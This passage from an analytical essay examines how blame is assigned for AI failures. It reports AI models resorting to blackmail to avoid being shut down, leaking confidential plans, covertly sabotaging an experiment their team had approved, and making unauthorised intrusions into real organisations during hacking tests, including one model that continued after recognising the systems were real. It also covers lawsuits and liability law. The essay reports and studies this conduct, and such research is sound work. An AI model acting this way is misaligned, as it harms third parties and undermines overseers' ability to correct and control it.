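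Vaughan calls what happened the normalization of deviance. She told Astronomy that NASA kept finding and fixing new problems with the O-rings until people there came to accept the failures as routine. Each flight that came back safely made the next case of erosion look more ordinary. Her later work on the shuttle Columbia describes a similar gradual slide. Foam had been coming loose for years, and a few days after the accident NASA's programme manager held up a piece and discounted it as a probable cause, saying "We were comfortable with it."

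This differs from the pen experiments, in which the receptionist kept reminding everyone of the rule. NASA had accepted the erosion as a tolerable risk through its official procedures. An employee could therefore follow every procedure and see nothing unusual while a part was not working as intended.

The release of HH resembles this in one respect, because OpenAI seems to have followed its procedure while the model violated the Model Spec. But Vaughan's explanation depends on people noticing a problem and accepting it over time. NASA had concerns about the O-rings from the late 1970s, years before the accident. OpenAI had no release test that could have shown sycophancy rising from one version to the next, and there is no public evidence that its managers reviewed the problem before earlier updates and judged it tolerable. It also reversed the April update within days, which organisations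 don't usually do with something they regard as routine. A single bad decision under uncertainty explains the release at least as well.

The concept fits the return to GG better. Altman had publicly described the recent updates as too sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further. It therefore knowingly kept a version with a milder form of the fault as the default for hundreds of millions of people. But it was also testing fixes, and GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating. To show that deviance had become normal at OpenAI, someone would need the records of the releases before April, including any concerns testers raised about sycophancy and managers' replies.

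## Failures in testing: the 2025 blackmail experiment and the 2026 intrusions

OpenAI's tests failed to catch the flattery of April 2025. Tests can also bring out bad behaviour that users have never seen, and then people disagree about whether the model or the test was abnormal. In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", its term for harmful acts that an AI agent chooses for its own ends against its operator's wishes. An agent is a model that works through tools such as email. In the best-known experiment, models tried to blackmail an executive who planned to shut them down.

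### An invented company

The company and the executive were fictional. As Salib (2025) explains in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, the researchers told each of 16 models that a company had bought it to handle email, and gave it the company's emails and tools for sending its own. In some versions, the system prompt also set a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model could learn from the emails that an executive called Kyle was about to replace it and was having an affair. Other emails sometimes showed that colleagues had failed to change Kyle's mind, which made persuasion look pointless.

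*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives the results for five models from five companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

In a post reproduced in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, wrote that either of two factors was sufficient for misconduct: a conflict between the agent's goals and its developers', or a threat to replace the agent or reduce its autonomy. No model blackmailed anyone under control prompts that removed the reasons for misconduct. Removing only the conflict did not prevent misconduct. According to Salib, models with no assigned goal still misbehaved at high rates when they learned that their replacement would share their goals.

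The researchers studied a conflict without a threat in another scenario, where an apparent competitor asked the agent for confidential plans. The rates varied much more here. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked the plans in 4 per cent of runs and GPT-4o in 6 per cent, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models did so in 99 or 100 per cent.

If Lynch is right, the conflict and the threat form a disjunctive structure, in which either is enough without the other, at least for models that misbehave nearly every time with either one alone. An engineer who removed only the threat, then restored it and removed only the conflict, would see little change either time and might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Blackmail also needed the email about the affair and weights that produced a blackmail threat in response to it. Most of the argument about the study concerns those weights and the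 prompt as a whole.

### Does a contrived prompt excuse the response?

Few real prompts resemble this one, in which the agent learns about its replacement and a scandal from the same set of emails and has no honest objection that seems likely to work. The researchers acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer other options. They called a more extreme variant, in which the agent could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, "extremely contrived".

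Lynch said that the researchers went through hundreds of versions of the prompt to find one that triggered blackmail in Claude. The 96 per cent rate therefore comes from a scenario they selected because it produced blackmail. If one prompt in 300 produced blackmail 96 per cent of the time and the other 299 never did, the average across all 300 would be 0.32 per cent. The selection explains less of the blackmail by other companies' models, because the researchers had tuned the prompts on Claude and were surprised that they worked on other models.

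*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues more broadly that research on scheming (an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend) is repeating mistakes from the ape-language research of the 1960s and 1970s, such as relying on anecdotes. It does not claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future models. The blackmail study is better than an anecdote because it had control prompts and many runs, but its rates come from a handful of scenarios.

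These objections show that the prompt was rare. If only frequency counts, the prompt is the cause, because the same weights handle ordinary email without incident.

The prompt was rare, but it broke no rule. The researchers were free to write it, and a user could innocently give an agent a mailbox with some of the same features. Blackmail is wrong even if the occasion for it arises only once, and no developer intends an assistant to do it. The response and the weights behind it, rather than the prompt, therefore count as abnormal under both the prescriptive norm and the norm of proper functioning. Carmakers use similar reasoning in crash tests. Few owners will ever hit a wall head-on at the test speed, but engineers still blame the seat belt if it tears.

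The forced choice still left the models a permissible option. A model could accept its replacement, which the researchers counted as failure but which would have harmed nobody. The narrow set of options helps to explain the high rates of blackmail and is a good reason not to expect them in offices, but it doesn't make blackmail acceptable.

Critics have a stronger argument if the models took the scenario for fiction, since blackmail in a story has no victim. The available evidence does not favour the simplest version of this argument. Salib reports that when Anthropic had models consider whether they were in a test before acting, they blackmailed less often in the runs where they suspected one. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour, so a model that never mentions a test could still be continuing a story.

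*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a forum post, defends artificial scenarios because they put the assistant's character in a specific frame and let researchers see what it would do with particular priorities. That is a good reason to run such tests, but they don't show how often the behaviour would occur in normal use.

Even the rarity of the prompt depends on how we describe it. Salib argues that similar situations arise frequently, since companies keep replacing their models. Replacement is routine, but the blackmail rates apply to a narrower case that is not routine, in which the man replacing the model has a secret and nobody can persuade him to change his mind.

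### Later models on the same test

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that, as of May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the test, meaning that it never resorted to blackmail. If we compare Opus 4's blackmail with its behaviour under the control prompts, the prompt stands out as the cause. The later results let us also compare it with the response of a newer Claude model to the same prompt, and in that comparison the weights stand out instead.

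The training that produced those weights is another candidate. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in a longer post also called *Teaching Claude Why*, attributed such behaviour largely to a gap in Claude 4's training rather than to training that rewarded it. Most of the helpfulness and harmlessness data came from ordinary chats without tools. They suggest that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in the fiction it had learned from. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. As with OpenAI's missing test for sycophancy, nobody has pointed to a rule that required Anthropic to fill the gap.

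A perfect score can also be misleading. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on thousands of scenarios resembling the test, in which the assistant always behaved well. The training reduced the misconduct rate across three tests from 22 per cent to only 15 per cent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a much smaller set of chats, in which users asked for advice about their own dilemmas, worked equally well and gave better results on a broader assessment.

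Anthropic had trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, partly on scenarios like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The test prompt was still rare among users' requests but had become familiar in training, so a good response to it was weaker evidence of how the model would handle other unusual prompts.

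The perfect scores cover only Claude. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested recent models from six companies, using new simulated scenarios instead of the blackmail test. In one scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory objected to an experiment, but its team then approved it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 in one of 20. Ten other models never did so in a combined 200 runs, although most of them sometimes intervened without permission and told the team they had done so.

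These samples are small. The method that Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars gives a range of about 34 to 74 per cent for the true rate when the result is 11 cases in 20, and up to 16 per cent when it is none in 20. They also developed the scenario by repeatedly trying it on certain models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and warn against reading the results as a ranking. Gemini raised the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, which gives little reason to think that suspecting a test caused the sabotage.

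### What the companies named as abnormal

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models' hacking skills when some of the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. These organisations were real, unlike Kyle in the blackmail experiment.

Anthropic at first mainly blamed the test. It had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) judged the three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks. On this account, the abnormal condition was a malfunction in the test, and the models' belief that everything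 they encountered was simulated was arguably reasonable.

The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Intrusions were therefore rare across all runs, but their rate in misconfigured tests is unknown because Anthropic did not report how many runs had an open connection. If there were only 60 such runs, one in ten would have led to an intrusion.

The misconfiguration also can't explain why the models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems it had reached were real and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 considered that they might be real, but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An experimental model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, although Anthropic thought it should have stopped sooner. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

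A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic gave more weight to the models' conduct. It blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. It also mentioned a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection could not explain those actions.

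The 2026 incidents also weaken the argument that a model's misconduct matters less if the model believes it is in a story. Someone could discount the blackmail on those grounds, because the model might have taken Kyle for a fictional character. In Anthropic's incidents, however, models mistook real organisations for part of an exercise and caused real harm. A developer therefore needs a model to behave acceptably even when it is wrong about whether a situation is fictional.

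Anthropic had told the models that they did not have internet access, but had not instructed them to stay off the internet. A model that found a connection could therefore conclude that the statement was false without having disobeyed anything. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, so the same conduct would in future break an explicit rule. Before that change, a model could be compared with someone who breaks a norm unknowingly and so seems less of a cause. The comparison does not excuse what Opus 4.7 did after it recognised that the systems were real.

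Anthropic also suspected that the incidents were at least partly related to flawed training tasks, including some that a model could solve only by cheating. During a month-long freeze that began in April, it had flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use. If the suspicion is right, the models' recklessness was a result of Anthropic's own work, as the blackmail would be if it came from the gap in Claude 4's training. Anthropic wrote that many factors contributed, but that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, an approach that does not require deciding which condition was "the cause".

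OpenAI's explanation shifted in the same direction. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI wrote that it had first understood the attack mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI wrote that the incident occurred during "routine testing", with certain safeguards disabled so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. But it stressed that the test conditions did not reflect its normal production environment, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026). Both descriptions can be true because they use different reference classes. Disabled safeguards were ordinary for laboratory tests, so the decision to run the test does not stand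 out, but the same conditions were unusual compared with paying customers' conversations, which suggests that customers have little to fear.

### California names the developer's decision

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". It blames OpenAI's decision to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on these allegations.

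CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented". OpenAI also described it as unprecedented. An unprecedented attack can still be foreseeable, so these descriptions do not answer California's allegation that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and had ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the incident. The general warnings show that OpenAI foresaw attacks of this type. The alleged signs would matter more, because they would show that OpenAI had reason to doubt this particular test environment.

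In the Raine case, OpenAI called a user's conduct unforeseeable, but here OpenAI itself supposedly should have foreseen the harm. Evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger could make the company seem more of a cause, as with the drivers in the parking study.

In its complaint, California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The larger figure comes from OpenAI's reports to investigators and is not a count of successful attacks.

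The total also doesn't establish what was foreseeable in July. Only incidents that OpenAI knew about before the attack could have warned it, and the total includes later ones. For example, California cites an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. Without the number of tests, the total can't show how common loss of control was either. Eighty failures in a thousand tests would make it fairly common, while 80 in several million would make it rare per test, though still something to plan for.

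The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* changes the reference class again by describing the experimental model as one that OpenAI "released". A model without its usual safeguards is abnormal compared with released products. But OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was for internal research only, and it was not unusual compared with other models in hacking tests.

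OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He added that OpenAI had worked extensively to understand and address the problem. Its steps included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

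### Usual in the laboratory, but contrary to a promise

In his reply, Pusateri appeals to a statistical norm, and there is evidence for that norm. Anthropic also tests models without the safeguards it adds for customers, and so did the UK AI Security Institute. There is a good reason to do this: a test with the safeguards on would partly measure the safeguards, and the company could fail to learn what the model itself can do. Anthropic adds that such testing is safe only if the test environment is properly contained.

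A practice can break a promise even if it is common. The Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI told the public it used appropriate safeguards throughout development and ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. If OpenAI gave those assurances and did not honour them, it cannot defend itself by pointing to the habits of other laboratories, because they had not made the same promises. Similarly, the assistants who took pens had not broken the rule for professors.

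We can see how much a promise might change the verdict by applying Icard and colleagues' formula to invented figures. Suppose laboratories switch off the safeguards in 95 per cent of hacking tests, and containment fails in 5 per cent. An intrusion needs both. As in the pharmacy example, we average frequency with permission. Failed containment is a malfunction and gets 0 for permission, so its normality is (0.05 + 0)/2 = 0.025. If nothing forbids switching off the safeguards, that decision has a normality of (0.95 + 1)/2 = 0.975 and a causal strength of

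1 − 0.975 + 0.975 × 0.025 = 0.05.

If the decision breaks a promise, its normality falls to (0.95 + 0)/2 = 0.475 and its causal strength rises to

1 − 0.475 + 0.475 × 0.025 = 0.54.

The decision goes from a background condition to a substantial cause, even though the test is the same. The failed containment still scores higher, at about 0.99.

Whether switching off the safeguards broke a promise depends on what OpenAI promised. An assurance of safeguards "throughout" development could cover testing, but OpenAI can argue that a sealed environment was the appropriate safeguard there. It could also keep a promise of strict control through containment and monitoring alone, provided that they worked.

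Monitoring is the weaker part of OpenAI's position. Avcioglu reported OpenAI's account that the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and that the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July. California alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. The two versions conflict over who noticed first, but in both OpenAI found out days after the attack. If OpenAI promised constant oversight that covered these tests, the delay is hard to reconcile with that promise.

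In the xAI case, the company accused an employee of breaking an internal rule. Here, California accuses OpenAI itself of breaking a supposed promise to outsiders, who can compare the company's statements with its reports. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which would be harder for the public to check.

OpenAI's misleading assurance contributed to the attack only if it led someone, such as a regulator or Hugging Face, to take fewer precautions. OpenAI could have avoided misleading anyone by testing its models under strict control, which might have prevented the attack, or by admitting that its control was loose, which by itself would not have prevented it.

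The lawsuit contains a similar distinction. Part of California's claim under its Unfair Competition Law concerns misleading statements, while its public nuisance claim concerns the danger from the testing. If OpenAI had been completely frank about the tests, it could have answered the charge of misleading statements but not the nuisance claim, because the organisations at risk had not agreed to the tests.

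## Misuse before jurors and in the law

If a lawsuit over an AI failure reaches a jury, the jurors may have to divide responsibility among the company, the user and the injured person. In two experiments from 2026, members of the public judged invented incidents of this kind. Neither experiment varied rarity and rule-breaking separately, so the results cannot show which matters more. Laws and technical standards also have tests for misuse, and several of these tests combine what a company forbids with what people are likely to do anyway.

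### An AI that hacks a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants that a widely used AI had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. In their first study, a user called Henry Brown had only asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI had chosen hacking on its own. The 50 participants rated the AI's causal role at 80.4 out of 100 on average, and Brown's at 42.2.

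The later studies varied how much Brown had decided, added the AI's developer, and split the AI into a language model that plans and a tool that acts. The table gives the average causal ratings.

| What Brown did | Added to the story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | Nothing | 82.0 | 62.2 | – |
| Asked only for money | Nothing | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| Only mentioned that he wanted campaign funds | Nothing | 48.0 | 78.1 | – |
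| Ordered the hacking | Developer ignored a warning from its tests | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Asked only for money | Developer did too little testing | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Ordered the hacking | AI split into two parts | 88.7 | Model 51.8, tool 56.7 | – |
| Asked only for money | AI split into two parts | 25.0 | Model 68.7, tool 78.4 | – |

Brown's rating was 31 points higher, and the AI's was 17 points lower, when he ordered the hacking than when he asked for money. That looks like abnormal inflation for Brown and supersession for the AI, since an order to rob a bank, unlike a request for money, breaks the law. But the order is surely also rarer, shows that Brown intended the harm, and leaves the AI less to decide. The story's wording also differs, with Brown described as "a malicious user" in one version and just "a user" in the other, so some participants may have been expressing blame.

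Carro and Lagnado favour an explanation based on autonomy, in which people see an obedient AI as under the control of whoever gave the order. Participants' written explanations in the first study give this some support. Autonomy came up in 20 per cent of them, norm violations in 18 per cent, and intent or foreseeability in 26 per cent. The scheme for sorting the explanations had no category for rarity.

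Another study swapped the roles, so that the AI made the harmless request for money and Brown chose to hack the bank. Brown scored about 92 and the AI about 27. In each role, Brown scored higher than the AI had in the same role. The human also scored higher in either role when one of them ordered the hacking and the other carried it out. The same breach seems to count more against a person than against an AI.

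#### What the developer's presence changed

When Brown had asked only for money, adding the developer lowered his causal rating from 50.9 to 38.1 but did not significantly change the AI's. When Brown had ordered the hacking, adding the developer did not significantly change either rating. On these results, a developer's carelessness reduces a user's perceived causal role only if the user meant well.

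The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from comparing two studies with different participants, whose average ages were 38 and 46, and the drop was only just significant (p = 0.040). The story about Brown also changed. In the version with the developer, he went grocery shopping while the AI worked, although the developer expected users to supervise it continuously. He ignored a stated policy, yet participants rated him as less of a cause than the Brown in the original story. A version in which he stayed at his desk would show whether the policy made any difference.

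Splitting the AI into two parts lowered Brown's rating further, from 50.9 to 25.0, although he did nothing differently. The number of possible causes in a story can evidently matter as much as anyone's conduct. An incident report that lists the model, the search tool and the safety filter separately may therefore make the user seem less of a cause than one that refers only to "the chatbot".

Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking and the developer had ignored a warning, they put the likelihood at 59 out of 100 without Brown and 24 without the AI, but still rated Brown as much more of a cause. They may have assumed that someone else would have given the order, since the AI was known to be capable of such attacks. Their causal ratings did not simply follow their views about what would have prevented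 the harm, which is hard to explain with a purely counterfactual theory.

### When the AI cannot be at fault

An AI system cannot be a defendant or pay damages, so jurors who think it was at fault must assign that fault to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how they reassign it, using 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each read two of four invented cases and divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the other three.

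Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) assigned the AI some of the fault at least once. The amount of fault they assigned was only weakly related to how much they thought AI systems could plan and control themselves, so people apparently can blame an AI without believing it has much of a mind.

In one case, an author emails his unpublished novel to an editor, who uploads it to a chatbot for feedback. The chatbot's maker trains on uploads by default, strangers later extract passages from it, and the author loses a book deal worth $100,000. Three participants initially divided responsibility in the same way, assigning 10 per cent to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI. They disagreed about how to divide it once the AI was excluded.

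| How the participant reassigned the AI's 15 per cent | Author | Company | Editor | Most the author can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it to the company | 10 | 55 | 35 | $90,000 |
| In proportion to the existing shares | 12 | 47 | 41 | $88,000 |
| To the author and the editor, along with some of the company's share | 25 | 30 | 45 | $75,000 |

The last column assumes comparative negligence, a rule that deducts the victim's share of the fault from the damages.

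How often blame moved to the user or the victim depends on the baseline. If the company should take over the AI's whole share, some of that share went to the user or the victim instead in 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, or 73 per cent. If everyone's share should grow in proportion, the figure is 26 of 95, or 27 per cent. The higher figure relies on the contested legal position that a company is responsible for its AI as an employer is for an employee. The lower figure is safer evidence because it counts only participants who gave the user or the victim more blame than proportional rescaling would.

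Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless deployers and users jointly liable, so that a victim could collect full damages from whichever of them can pay. That would help when blame shifts from the AI to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim, because that reduces the damages owed.

In one case, a fan makes fake recordings of an influencer begging for her life and shares them on a forum. He had accepted the forum's rules, which prohibit fake recordings of real people. A scammer then uses one of the recordings to trick the influencer's husband out of $100,000. Participants divided the fault roughly as the researchers had intended, assigning most of it to the fan. But all participants read about the forum's rule, and none were told whether its members posted such recordings often or rarely.

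The results are also weaker evidence about untrained intuition than Carro and Lagnado's. Before they saw any case, the mock jurors learned that an act counts as fault only if it was careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. They all had university degrees, and they decided alone instead of deliberating as a jury would.

One participant's answers suggest how flexible judgements of foreseeability can be. The participant first gave the author of the leaked novel 20 per cent of the fault. After learning of a rule under which any fault at all would leave the author with nothing, the participant changed this to zero, explaining that the author could not have foreseen what the editor would do. Among participants who learned of a rule with such a cut-off, only 10 of 258 responses crossed it.

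### A breach that three customers in ten commit

The invented pharmacy chatbot can serve as a test case for the legal definitions. Its terms forbid customers from entering anyone else's prescription, but they do so in three chats in ten. Suppose a customer, Nora, enters her father's prescription, and the bot mixes up his medicines with hers. He takes the wrong dose and ends up in hospital. Assume the bot would have made this mistake with any system prompt.

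Nora's entry was forbidden but common. If the pharmacy chain borrowed OpenAI's wording from the Raine case, it could accurately call her conduct "unauthorised" but not "unforeseeable".

#### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes the use a company intends from the misuse it should expect. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider, here the pharmacy chain, is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems".

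The chain therefore decides what counts as misuse, but if the Act classes the chatbot as high-risk, the chain has to assess the dangers of foreseeable misuse as well as those of proper use. Nora has no comparable duties, because the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use a system for personal purposes.

A ban in the terms of use may not determine the bot's intended purpose, because the definition refers to the instructions for use, promotional and sales material, and technical documentation. If the chain's advertisements invite customers to keep track of the whole family's medicines, Nora can argue that she used the bot for its intended purpose despite the ban.

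White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) says the definition of foreseeable misuse does not explain whether the provider, the deployer or someone else determines the intention. The definition of intended purpose seems to answer this, since it names the provider. A harder question is how likely a misuse must be to count as reasonably foreseeable, and the Act gives no figure. Three chats in ten must be enough. One chat in 10,000 probably would be too, because it is well known that people look after their relatives' medicines. Frequent misuse is good evidence that a company could foresee it, but the definition does not require misuse to be frequent.

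A breach of terms has different consequences at work. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers of general-purpose AI were already excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies to limit their exposure to regulation. An article of the same title on CEE Legal Matters describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone in a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. That would change the system's intended purpose for that company, which could unknowingly become the provider of a high-risk system.

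A provider can thus pass on a legal burden by forbidding a use, even one it knows is popular. The high-risk duties have not started yet. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment.

#### Foreseeable use and the victim's own fault

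The AI Act mostly regulates what companies must do before anything goes wrong. Nora's father would rely instead on the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, which covers software. He would have to prove that the bot was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but not that the chain was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take its reasonably foreseeable use into account.

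The European Commission's 2022 proposal referred to "the reasonably foreseeable use and misuse of the product", as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows. The adopted article mentions only use, but under the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children.

This adds a condition that the AI Act's definition lacks, because a misuse such as drunk driving can be foreseeable and still be unreasonable. Helping an elderly father with his medicines is a much more sympathetic reason to break a rule, so a court would probably count Nora's entry as foreseeable use. The chain also could not win just by producing its terms, because the preamble says that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and the directive does not let a company exclude its liability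 to an injured person by contract.

The terms might still affect how much the chain owes, depending on who was hurt. Under the directive, an injured person's fault can reduce or remove the company's liability, but a third party's act cannot. Nora's father did nothing wrong, and Nora is a third party in his claim, so the chain would owe him full compensation. If Nora had taken the wrong dose herself, the chain could argue that her own fault contributed, even though her breach would be the same and just as common.

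Even then, a breach of terms is not automatically fault. A court would have to decide whether Nora had been careless, and the chain's records would show that many other customers do the same. That makes it harder to portray her as unusually reckless, though it does not prove that the habit is sensible.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older summaries, such as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, give 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date.

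#### Abnormal use of a medical device

IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, defines "abnormal use" as a deliberate act or omission that goes against normal use (roughly, use according to the instructions) and that the manufacturer could not reasonably have done more to control through the user interface. Sabotage is a clear example. The definition does not depend on frequency, and breaking the rules is not enough to meet it. An intended but mistaken action that falls short of abnormal use counts as a "use error", which the manufacturer is expected to study and design against.

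Nora entered the prescription deliberately, although the instructions prohibited it. But the chain could have had the pharmacy's bot ask whose prescription it was, or refuse one with a different name from the customer's account. If the bot counts as a medical device and such measures are reasonable but missing, her entry is not abnormal use, and the chain has to treat it as a design problem.

The definition does not mention how often people do something, but frequency matters indirectly, because a mistake that customers make in 30 per cent of chats is easy to discover and worth some effort to prevent. Even when a use is abnormal, the standard does not excuse the manufacturer from considering protections outside the interface, such as checking the final dose before the bot displays it.

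In Hitchcock and Knobe's account, people regard a condition as abnormal and therefore look there for a remedy. IEC 62366-1 reverses this order: an engineer who follows the standard has to look for a remedy in the design first, and may call the user's behaviour abnormal only when no reasonable design remedy is left.

#### California's ban on blaming the AI

AB 316, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The pharmacy chain could not escape liability by saying that nobody told the bot to merge the two prescriptions.

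Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that this excuse could otherwise appeal to jurors. When Brown had asked only for money, participants rated the AI as far more of a cause than him. They still gave the AI a high causal rating when they learned that the developer had done too little testing, but they then rated the developer at least as high.

AB 316 contains no test of rarity or rule-breaking, and it leaves the chain's other defences in place. The chain can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault, presumably Nora, because she broke the terms. If she were the injured person, her share of the fault would reduce her damages.

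The mock-juror study gives some reason to worry about this, because some participants who could no longer assign fault to the AI gave more of it to the user or the victim. A law that stops a company from blaming its AI could therefore make a jury harsher on Nora. Nguyen and colleagues did not test AB 316, though, and their instructions said only that an AI cannot bear fault. Jurors might respond differently if a judge also explained that companies cannot use an AI's autonomy as a defense.

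In a California case, the frequency of a misuse would matter because it bears on whether the defendant could have foreseen it. Under the state's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to some product liability claims only if it was so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it. A misuse that customers commit in three out of ten chats can hardly be extraordinary.

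### Comparing the verdicts

| Test | What the ban contributes | What the frequency contributes | Verdict on Nora's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Helps to put her entry outside the intended purpose | Evidence that the chain could foresee it | Foreseeable misuse, which the chain must plan for if the bot is high-risk |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Possible evidence of fault, if Nora is the one injured | Evidence that the use was foreseeable | Full liability to her father if the bot was defective, perhaps less to Nora |
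| IEC 62366-1 | Helps to define normal use | Nothing directly | Not abnormal use while the chain could reasonably improve the interface |
| AB 316 | Nothing | Nothing | The chain cannot blame the bot's autonomy, but can still blame Nora |

In ordinary causal judgment, people might well be harder on Nora, as they were on the professor in the pen study, whose breach was also common. Under the EU rules, customers' frequent breaches count against the company that wrote the terms. The difference arises partly because readers of the pen story have to say who caused a problem, while a regulator or court also has to ask who could have prevented it. A company that can see three breaches in every ten chats is better placed to prevent the problem than any single customer.

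The verdicts would change if the bot asked whether the prescription was the customer's own and Nora, in a hurry, said yes. Other customers may well tell the same lie, so her answer could still be foreseeable misuse under the AI Act. But the chain would have a better case for calling it abnormal use, unless it could reasonably have checked the name on the prescription as well. If Nora were injured, a court would also find it easier to call her careless, because she would have answered a direct question falsely rather than just ignored a clause in the terms. Her father's claim would be less affected, because he told the bot nothing.
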